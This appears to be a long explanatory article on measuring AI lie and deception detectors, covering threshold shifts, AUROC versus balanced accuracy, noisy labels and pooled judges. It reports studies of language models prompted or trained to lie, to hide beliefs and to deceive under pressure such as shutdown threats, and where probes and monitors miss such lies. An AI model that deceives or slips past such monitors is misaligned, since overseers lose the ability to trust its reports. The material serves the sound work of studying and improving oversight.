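A threshold is a fixed number, so it stops working if all the scores shift. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and a threshold at the midpoint, but on a new kind of material its scores for lies and truths all rise by the same amount.

| Rise in all scores (standard deviations) | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.88 |
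| 1 | 98% | 44% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 100% | 97% | 0.52 |

AUROC is 0.95 in every row because the ranking doesn't change. The scores can rise like this for reasons unrelated to honesty. For example, Apollo's probes sometimes reacted to the topic of deception, which would raise the scores of both honest and dishonest answers about fraud.

Thresholds also fail to carry over from one data set to another for other classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious prompts, reports that the best threshold for a single classifier ranged from 0.01 on some data sets to 0.73 on another. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 percentage points on one data set and by less than one point on two others.

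Choosing the threshold on labelled validation data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested classifiers that detect pneumonia in images of children. Replacing a threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. Choosing it on the test labels, which nobody could do in practice, would have added another 0.083.

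If lies become rarer but otherwise resemble the old ones, the threshold that maximises plain accuracy rises, while the one that maximises balanced accuracy stays the same. With an AUROC of 0.95 and 5% lies, the threshold for plain accuracy is about 1.3 standard deviations above the midpoint. It catches 46% of lies, flags 0.8% of truths and has a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Someone who chose this threshold deliberately would still have a shortfall of 0.15 in the earlier table.

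A large shortfall therefore doesn't always mean that the developer made a mistake. At this AUROC, a team that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would choose a threshold that catches 50% of lies. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.745, well below the best value of 0.878, but that threshold may be the one the team needs.

### Thresholds set on ordinary conversations

Many lie-detection studies set thresholds on ordinary conversations because labelled lies are scarce. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released one such study, Liars' Bench, in 2025, and it inspired the contest's validation sets. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for new data sets, it has 72,863 labelled lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, in seven data sets. Al Zami and colleagues explain that its threshold flags 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At that threshold, probes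 trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the data sets.

Near-chance balanced accuracy can result from poor ranking or from a badly placed threshold, and both occur in one Liars' Bench data set. In this data set, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On these denials by Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's mean probe had an AUROC of 0.12. A second probe, trained the same way except that it used the model's middle layer, ranked the lies well but detected none of them at the 1% threshold.

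One possible explanation is that short denials, honest or not, get lower scores than typical answers to everyday instructions. A threshold set on Alpaca would then be too high for every reply in the data set. Setting the threshold on honest replies from the same setting would address this, and it doesn't require any labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues tried this with six detectors, setting thresholds to flag 1% of each data set's own honest answers. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models. Moving the threshold therefore solves only part of the problem, and detectors also need to separate the highest-scoring truths from the lies.

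Averages on Liars' Bench also need care, because the kinds of lie differ between models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used three of its settings but had data on all three only for Llama. Gemma's lies came from a game in which the model makes false claims about itself, while Mistral's and Qwen's came from the two settings with harmful requests. If a threshold appears to fail on Gemma but work on Mistral, the reason may be the kind of lie rather than the model.

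### Models trained to lie

In the UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney and colleagues also used Alpaca, setting the threshold of each probe to flag 1% of Alpaca answers. They did the same for a classifier based on the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations as the model answers "did you lie?", so they added that question after each Alpaca answer. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect's written reasoning, gave a grade from 0 to 10. They counted 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose without tuning it on data.

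They tested all four detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to hide something. The table gives the medians for the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. The best values come from the bell curves.

| Detector | Prompted: AUROC | Best | Actual | Trained: AUROC | Best | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
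| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

All three did much worse on the trained models, but for different reasons. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell by 0.33. The highest balanced accuracy it could have reached fell by only 0.15, so more than half of the drop came from the placement of the threshold. For the unrelated questions, about three-quarters of the drop came from poorer ranking. These splits are rough because the median AUROC and the median balanced accuracy may come from different models.

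On the trained models, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes had the same AUROC, but the Did-You-Lie probe had much higher balanced accuracy. This is probably because its threshold, which was set to flag 1% of honest answers, flagged more of them on the new material. If the scores follow bell curves and the AUROC is 0.75, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the Apollo probe's 0.52. To reach 0.65, a detector would have to flag at least 13% of honest answers. The Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy therefore doesn't make it the better detector for someone who wants few false alarms.

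Training a model can change its scores even if the lie stays the same. Unlike the Apollo probe, the Did-You-Lie probe worked well on an ordinary model prompted to hide that it knew the user's gender, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. It did much worse on models trained to hide such things, a drop that Cooney and colleagues attribute to the training.

The detector that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that this test favours the detector, because they kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. On prompted lies, it scored at least 0.74 for every model that reasons before answering, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for four older models that don't. Balanced accuracy alone can't show whether the detector is unable to rank those four models' answers or ranks them well but rarely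 gives a grade as high as 8.

Better ranking on these trained models seems possible. *Telling FIBS* reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for its probe on the Qwen 3.6 versions, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. With a well-placed threshold, an AUROC of 0.94 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.86.

### Reversed rankings

If AUROC is below 0.5, the detector tends to score truths above lies, and no threshold makes its flags useful. In the contest, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.338 on Gemma's Iris transcripts.

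Chance is an unlikely explanation for the AUROC of 0.338. Each validation set had 400 transcripts per model, and if half were lies, random scores would give an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5 two-thirds of the time. The 0.338 is more than five times that far from 0.5. The same probe's 0.491 on Nemotron's Iris transcripts is well within the range that chance would produce.

As with the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested, reversing the scores would improve results on one set and worsen them on another. The 0.338 would become 0.662, but the same probe's 0.705 on Gemma's Notus transcripts would become 0.295. Reversal therefore helps only if the user already knows which kind of lie to expect.

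EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider range of data sets. Each probe ranked some kinds of lie very well but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one other kind. EleutherAI's final white-box detector used only one linear probe, and only when the transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims that the judge could check.

A game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe can be perfect in one setting and reversed in another. A language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should give that bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the secret and the correct answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases may learn either one and will separate the 0s from the 1s perfectly. With rivals, the secret and the answer are opposites, so a probe that has learned the answer will rank every case backwards when it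 is used to detect the secret.

Including cases with rivals in the training data rules out a probe that tracks only the answer, but several other probes remain possible. More varied training data may therefore prevent known reversals but not new ones.

### When lies and truths have the same words

A detector can also get a good AUROC by picking up on something other than lying. In the Liars' Bench data set of false denials, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were claims not to know something. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. A detector that has learned this rule would flag honest denials too.

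Al Zami and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison limited to replies with exactly the same words, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On Llama, most of the directions they derived from role-play did no better than random directions. Another direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated the lies from the honest denials clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

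EleutherAI found that a judge can rank such replies without access to activations. It picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Three judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

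The judges were apparently using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. This often works because language models learn from much of the same text. But if developers trained a model to forget something, a judge that retained that information would label the model's honest "I don't know" a lie. These false alarms would get some of the judge's highest scores, so a stricter threshold wouldn't remove them.

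### Ranking or verdicts?

Researchers have good reason to prefer AUROC when they want to know what a detector has learned. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic researchers to fine-tune language models to detect lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* reports AUROC because accuracy depends on a threshold, which may be poorly chosen if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

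We can tell from the AUROC, but not from accuracy alone, that recalibrating the threshold would not fix that drop. Under the bell-curve assumption, even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.64 to 0.68 on the new kinds of lie.

Balanced accuracy is also easy to improve in a contest without making the detector any better. If a team knows that half the transcripts in a batch are lies, it can flag the half with the highest scores. This keeps the threshold near the midpoint even when the scores shift, and it needs no labels. The same rule would work very badly in ordinary use, because if only 5% of the transcripts were lies, it would flag at least 47% of the truths.

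However, anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold before seeing the labels. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is a file that stores a fixed threshold along with the probe's weights. A low AUROC would show that such a detector is poor, but even with a high AUROC, its stored threshold may fail on new conversations.

The contest's final measure also hides shifts in scores between data sets, because it averages the AUROCs of the separate sets and never compares a lie from one set with a truth from another. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on each of two equally large sets, but all the scores in the second are three standard deviations higher. Its average AUROC is 0.95, but its AUROC on the two sets combined is about 0.80. The combined figure is the relevant one for a monitor that reads all of a company's traffic, unless somebody sorts the conversations by type first.

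Since every entry included verdicts, the organisers could rank detectors by AUROC and also publish the balanced accuracy of their verdicts on the hidden sets. Developers can run a similar check by setting the threshold on all but one of their data sets, measuring recall and the false alarm rate on the one left out, and repeating this for each set. If the false alarm rate varies from 1% to 40% across sets, the detector may still be useful for ranking conversations for review, but its verdicts aren't safe to act on in a new setting.

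## When the labels are themselves judgements: noisy ground truth and noisy peers

All the measures so far count a disagreement between judge and label as the judge's mistake, but the label may be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of language models. When they labelled the data a second time, about a quarter of the labels changed.

### How a quarter of the labels changed

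As in the MASK benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues treated an answer under pressure as a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. The pressure could be a threat to shut the model down if it played chess too well.

At first they labelled the data by simple signals, such as whether a model agreed with the user more often once the user had expressed an opinion. But a language model's answers vary between runs, so some will move towards the user's opinion by chance, and the simple rule labelled each of these a lie. They therefore had GPT-5 review the candidates, giving it the correct answers and the details of each test.

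The review made the most difference to sycophancy and to self-sycophancy, where a model favours statements presented as its own. In self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable.

The 25% is how often two ways of labelling disagreed, not an error rate, because GPT-5's labels can be wrong too. One human annotator labelled five to ten transcripts in each of seven categories, and GPT-5 agreed with her on 53 of the 65 (82%). Agreement ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy, but with so few transcripts per category, the differences mean little.

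### Which statements count as lies

Some labels are unstable because it isn't clear what a lie is. The labelling instructions for GPT-5 were contradictory because they ruled out inferring intent but defined an omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information.

EleutherAI objects that the July contest counted any contradicted belief as a lie, although the traditional definition in philosophy also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement. In one example from Liars' Bench, a model explained that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would give a deceptive answer as an exercise, and then wrote that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The last sentence contradicts the model's belief, but the reply as a whole wouldn't mislead anyone. Sarcasm raises the same problem.

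Testing whether an AI's statements contradict its beliefs can also miss deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a museum's AI system that knows a prized vase is probably counterfeit. When the curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, it talks cheerfully about a new desk and doesn't mention the vase. The reply contains nothing false, but most people would call it deceptive.

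To measure how much the definition of deception matters, Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label the same 200 responses with two prompts. The older prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict, while the newer one allowed "ambiguous" as a third answer and counted omissions as deceptive.

| Model whose responses GPT-4o labelled | Deceptive, older prompt | Deceptive, newer prompt |
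|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Model after training that often rewarded undetected lies | 57.5% | 74.0% |

Training raised the measured rate of deception by 34 points with the older labelling prompt and by 44 points with the newer one. The two prompts disagreed on 33 of the trained model's 200 responses, and a human annotator who couldn't see either label agreed with the newer prompt on 28 of them. If both prompts were right wherever they agreed, and the annotator was right on the rest, 143 of the 200 responses (71.5%) were deceptive and 28 of the older prompt's 85 "truthful" labels were wrong.

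### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Suppose a share α of the "lie" labels and a share β of the "truth" labels are wrong, and that the errors are unrelated to the judge's scores once we know whether a statement is really a lie. If *A* is the true AUROC, we can work out the measured one by drawing one statement labelled a lie and one labelled a truth:

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the "lie" scores higher with probability *A*.
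- If only one label is wrong, the pair is really two lies or two truths, and the "lie" scores higher half the time.
- With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, and the "lie" scores higher with probability 1 − *A*.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.815. Even a perfect judge would score only 0.85.

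Menon and colleagues published this result in 2015, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits them with showing that the classifier with the best AUROC on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. This is because, under the formula, noisy labels shrink every judge's lead over chance by the same factor, 1 − α − β. In *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), the possible error of a classifier trained this way is divided by that factor, so it grows as the labels get worse. Noisy labels also make judges harder to compare. If the factor is 0.7, two judges 0.05 apart are measured as 0.035 apart, and it takes about twice as many statements to tell which is better.

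Real label errors often depend on the statement, because subtle lies are harder to label than blatant ones. When they do, the formula no longer holds exactly. But *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under a broad range of such errors, the statements most likely to be labelled lies are still the ones most likely to be lies. Maximising AUROC on the noisy labels therefore still leads to the right ranking.

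The formula can also test whether bad labels explain a poor result. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes hardly separated a model's spontaneous lies from its truthful answers to the same questions. The AUROC was as low as 0.53, compared with 0.90 or more for lies told on instruction. In some of their examples, the "deceptive" answer discloses the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful one, so some of the labels are doubtful. But one probe scored 0.61, and about three-quarters of the "lie" labels would have to be wrong for its true AUROC to be 0.95. Labels that bad seem unlikely, so the probe probably does miss most spontaneous lies.

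### Recall, precision and the Brier score

Recall and the false alarm rate move towards each other when labels are wrong:

measured recall = (1 − α) × recall + α × false alarm rate

measured false alarm rate = (1 − β) × false alarm rate + β × recall

Subtracting one from the other shows that Youden's J shrinks by the same factor as AUROC's lead over chance, 1 − α − β.

For precision, it is easier to start from the real classes. If a labeller calls a share *m* of the real lies truths and a share *u* of the real truths lies, then

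measured precision = precision × (1 − *m*) + (1 − precision) × *u*

The table applies these formulas to a judge that flags 80% of lies and 10% of truths, tested on 500 statements labelled lies and 500 labelled truths. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, 400 of the 1,000 are really lies, so *m* is 6.25% and *u* is 20.8%.

| Measure | With correct labels | With these labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 62.5% |
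| False alarm rate | 10% | 13.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Brier score, treating flags as 1 and 0 | 0.14 | 0.255 |

Precision hardly changes because the two kinds of label error nearly cancel out. Some false alarms count as catches because truths were mislabelled as lies, and about as many catches count as false alarms because lies were mislabelled as truths.

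A wrong label worsens the Brier score most when the judge is confident and right. If a judge gives a real lie a score of 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025 when the lie is labelled correctly, but 0.9025 when it is labelled "truth". The judge in the table therefore scores slightly worse than one that always answers 0.5, although it is much more useful.

The Brier score is still proper with noisy labels, but it rewards predicting the probability that a statement is labelled a lie, rather than the probability that it is one. Here, a statement that is certainly true has a 20.8% chance of being labelled a lie, so the judge minimises its expected Brier score by giving that statement a lie probability of 0.208. Recalibrating a judge on these labels would teach it to assign plainly honest statements a 21% probability of being lies.

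Label errors matter most when researchers claim a very low false alarm rate. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of truths, and 1% of the "truth" labels are wrong. Its measured false alarm rate is 1.9%, and about half of the apparent false alarms are lies that the labeller missed. To support a claimed false alarm rate of 0.1%, researchers need thousands of honest statements, and fewer than 0.1% of the "truth" labels can be wrong.

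### Wrong labels when lies are rare

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are lies, and a labeller recognises all of them but also labels 1% of the truths as lies. This labeller is very good by most standards, but it adds 990 false "lie" labels to the 1,000 correct ones, so almost half of its "lie" labels are wrong. In a set with equal numbers of lies and truths, the same error rate would make only about 1% of the "lie" labels wrong.

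With α at about 0.5, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.73. The probe with 95% recall appears to catch only 48% of lies, because it correctly leaves nearly all of the 990 mislabelled truths unflagged, and these count as missed lies. Its precision barely changes, from 49.0% to 49.5%. The data also appear to contain twice as many lies as they really do.

Missed lies have the opposite effect. If the labeller overlooked half of the real lies and made no other mistakes, measured recall would stay at 95%, but measured precision would fall from 49.0% to 24.5%.

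Errors among the "lie" labels are fairly easy to fix, since somebody can reread all 1,990 responses. Finding missed lies among 98,000 "truth" labels is much harder. A common shortcut is to reread only the responses where the judge and the label disagree, but this misses any mistakes they share.

### When judge and labeller make the same mistakes

If the judge tends to be wrong about the same statements as the labeller, the measured AUROC is too high. For the same 1,000 statements, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the judge might give mislabelled truths the same scores as real lies, and mislabelled lies the same scores as real truths. If its AUROC against the labels were 0.95, its true AUROC would be only about 0.83.

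This may have happened in the data from Hopkins and colleagues, who tested their fine-tuned detectors on equal numbers of lies and truths. With this balance, the highest AUROC a judge can reach equals the share of correct labels, if the label errors are unrelated to its scores. If GPT-5's labels were right 82% of the time, as the human check suggests, the maximum would be about 0.82. But the detectors reached 0.95 on kinds of lie they had trained on, and Qwen3-235B, prompted without fine-tuning, reached 0.98 to 0.99.

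Perhaps the labels are better than a check of 65 transcripts suggests, or the annotator made some of the mistakes. Another explanation is that the detectors make many of the same mistakes as GPT-5. Fine-tuning on GPT-5's labels could teach a detector those mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues suspect something similar for self-sycophancy, where a detector may learn to recognise agreement instead of lying.

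If so, part of the drop on new kinds of lie may come from the labels. A detector can learn the labeller's mistakes on the types of lie it trains on, but what it learns may not apply to other types, where the labeller's mistakes would lower its score. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, a measured AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 would correspond to a true one of 0.79 to 0.86. These figures only illustrate how much the labels could matter, because nobody has measured α and β for these data.

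The risk is greater when models from the same family label both the training data and the final results. In some experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the responses that trained their probes, and GPT-4o, with the same prompt, to label the responses of their final models. They count a lie as undetected if GPT-4o labels it deceptive and the probe doesn't flag it. If both GPT models overlook some kind of deception, the probe never learns to catch it and it counts as honesty in the final results. GPT-4o agreed with a human on 86% of 50 responses, but the two GPT models could still miss the same kinds of deception.

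Collecting several labels for each response helps only with errors that vary from one label to the next, so running GPT-5 a hundred times won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) averages repeated yes-or-no labels to estimate the best AUROC that any judge could reach. Part of the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per item, so quadrupling the labels halves that part.

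### Estimating how common lies are from flags

Researchers who want to know how often a model lies, and not which responses are lies, can rearrange the earlier formula for the share of responses that a judge flags. This gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

share of lies = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Because the denominator is J, any error in the flagged share is multiplied by 1/J, and its variance by 1/J². For the Werewolf players in WOLF, J is 0.131, so the error is multiplied by about 7.65.

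Suppose the same players judge 1,000 new statements and flag 50% of them. The corrected share of lies is 45%, but if they had flagged 52%, it would be 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give a formula for its variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *x*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / J²

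Here *p* is the flagged share of *n* new statements, *x* is the corrected share of lies, *R* is recall and *F* is the false alarm rate. Researchers estimate *R* from *m*₁ known lies and *F* from *m*₀ known truths.

With the 1,228 lies and 483 truths in WOLF's counts, the 95% interval for the new statements runs from about 14% to 77%. Even an unlimited number of new statements would leave a margin of 21 points either way, because recall and the false alarm rate are uncertain. Reliably labelling 100 of the statements and ignoring the players would give a margin of about 10 points.

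Lee and colleagues also work out when a judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and suggest dividing the labelling effort unevenly between the two classes. In one of their examples, a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% needs about 200 human labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. The number is this low because the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the corrected share were a third, the same formula would give nearly 900 labels.

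Even a judge with a high J can give a badly wrong estimate of the lie rate when lies are rare. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate has a multiplier of only 1.06. But if one response in 1,000 is a lie and the false alarm rate on the new material is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate would be about twice the true figure. If the false alarm rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be about zero.

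A comparison between two models is just as sensitive to the false alarm rate. The monitor in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, with a recall of 84%, flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. With no false alarms, the corrected rates would be 5.7% and 2.5%. With a false alarm rate of 2%, they would be 3.4% and 0.1%. The card doesn't give the false alarm rate, so the drop between the models could be about half or almost total.

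Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against estimating a judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct the results for another. Suppose two models each lie 10% of the time and a judge catches 60% of the lies from each, but flags 10% of the first model's truths and 15% of the second's. If researchers correct the second model's results with the judge's error rates on the first, the second model appears to lie 19% of the time.

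Fiedler found large differences of this kind with judges that marked exam answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. A correction based on shared error rates then gave the wrong model as the more accurate one, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with an interval, before relying on any correction.

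*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and requires that J isn't zero, since a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth gives no information about the share of lies. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, works better with weak judges. It starts with the share of lies in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how often the judge flags the new responses compared with that sample. If the judge is useless, the adjustment should be close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the hand-labelled share.

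In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when J was low. But it needs hand labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the new responses. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids that bias as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

Neither method can correct for a bad definition or for mistakes in the hand labels. At best, they estimate how often the labeller would have said "lie". In the earlier example with 990 mislabelled truths, the labeller would have said "lie" for 2% of responses, twice the real rate of lying.

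### Pooling several judges

In WOLF, up to seven players listen to each statement. Averaging their suspicion scores should cancel out some of their individual errors. If the errors of *n* judges have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n* times that of a single judge. The group is therefore worth

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

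Seven judges count as seven independent judges when ρ = 0, but as only 1.75 when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only two independent ones.

Averaging several players' judgements multiplies sensitivity (d′) by the square root of the effective number of independent players. A single WOLF player has an AUROC of about 0.56. Averaging seven independent players would raise it to 0.65, but if their judgements had a correlation of 0.5, it would reach only 0.58. The correlation in WOLF isn't published, but it could well be high because the players hear the same debate.

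Judges built on different models may not be independent either. EleutherAI compared a Qwen judge and a Gemma model on a set of trivia questions. When one couldn't answer a question correctly, the other couldn't either about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% across all questions. If both failed equally often, the correlation between their failures would be about 0.95, and adding more such judges would help very little in detecting lies about general knowledge.

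Hopkins and colleagues also took a majority vote of GPT-5 and four other models, but the vote didn't agree with the human annotator more often than GPT-5 alone did in any category. On games, each of the five models agreed with the majority at least 95% of the time, but the majority agreed with the human on only six of ten transcripts. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, especially if they all follow the same instructions.

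A simple average also gives every judge the same weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates each judge's recall and false alarm rate without knowing the correct answers:

1. Start with a rough probability that each statement is a lie, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as labels and estimate the base rate and each judge's two rates.
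3. Recalculate each statement's probability with the odds form of Bayes' rule, multiplying the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio of each judge's verdict.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose judge A flags 80% of lies and 10% of truths, while B and C each flag 60% of lies and 40% of truths. If only A flags a statement, a majority vote labels it truthful. But A's flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the other two verdicts have ratios of 0.67 each. If half of all statements are lies, the odds that this one is a lie are about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

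The model can even use a judge that is usually wrong, by counting that judge's flags as evidence of honesty. This would be useful in Werewolf, where some listeners have reason to make false accusations.

But the calculation in step 3 assumes that the judges' errors are independent once we know whether the statement is a lie. If B and C were copies of the same model, they would always agree, and the Dawid-Skene model would therefore tend to rate both as accurate and A as unreliable. It also can't tell lies from truths if most of the judges are worse than chance, as the WOLF players seem to be in one of the paper's tables, because it could then fit the data consistently with every label reversed. A small set of reliable labels would help detect both problems.

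### Resampling by game

Correlated judgements also make ordinary error margins too small. WOLF's 1,711 judgements come from at most 100 games, or about 17 per game. If judgements from the same game have a correlation of even 0.1, the effective-number formula reduces those 17 to about 6.5, so the 1,711 judgements are worth about 650 independent ones.

A better method is to resample whole games. From 100 games, we draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keep every judgement from each game drawn. We recalculate the measure and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing individual judgements instead would treat seven reactions to one statement as seven separate pieces of evidence. Fiedler also recommends resampling in the units that the evaluation was built from when comparing models.

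If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for WOLF's J would be about 0.08 to 0.18. If correlation within games reduced the evidence as much as in the example, the interval would widen to about 0.05 to 0.22. The multiplier in the Rogan-Gladen correction could then be anything from about 5 to 22.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how errors cluster in real data. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against checklists of ten points each, and 85 of its 1,800 verdicts (4.7%) were wrong. Five of the 130 different checklist points accounted for 25 of the errors. Zhu resampled whole questions and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the error rate. Treating the verdicts as independent would give about 3.7% to 5.7%, which is less than half as wide.

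Zhu also shows that a judge's consistency doesn't indicate its accuracy. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on which answers were in the test. Measuring a judge's accuracy therefore requires some trustworthy labels.

### Asking judges to predict each other

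Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, is designed to get more information from a group than a vote does. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how the others will answer. The method favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of judges say "lie" but on average they expected only 25% to say so, "lie" is surprisingly popular and can be chosen over the majority answer. The method assumes that people who know something unusual often also know that others don't.

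In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested this with four language models on 871 code-review items, not on lies. Every version of the method reduced expected calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with a majority vote, but was also about one percentage point less accurate.

The loss is small but statistically significant, with p-values of 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039. A two-sided exact test gives these same values when two methods differ in correctness on six, eight or nine items and one method is wrong on all of them. So whenever the truth serum changed whether an answer was right, it appears to have turned a right answer into a wrong one. These items are few, but they are no evidence that the models' predictions about each other contained useful information. Liu found the same pattern on 150 general-knowledge and reasoning questions.

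Liu blames the models' shared training data, which makes their errors correlated, and their stated confidence, which isn't a coherent probability. The calibration improved because the method moderated extreme probabilities, which helps overconfident judges even if they have learned nothing from each other. A team with some labelled statements could try temperature scaling instead, which wouldn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.
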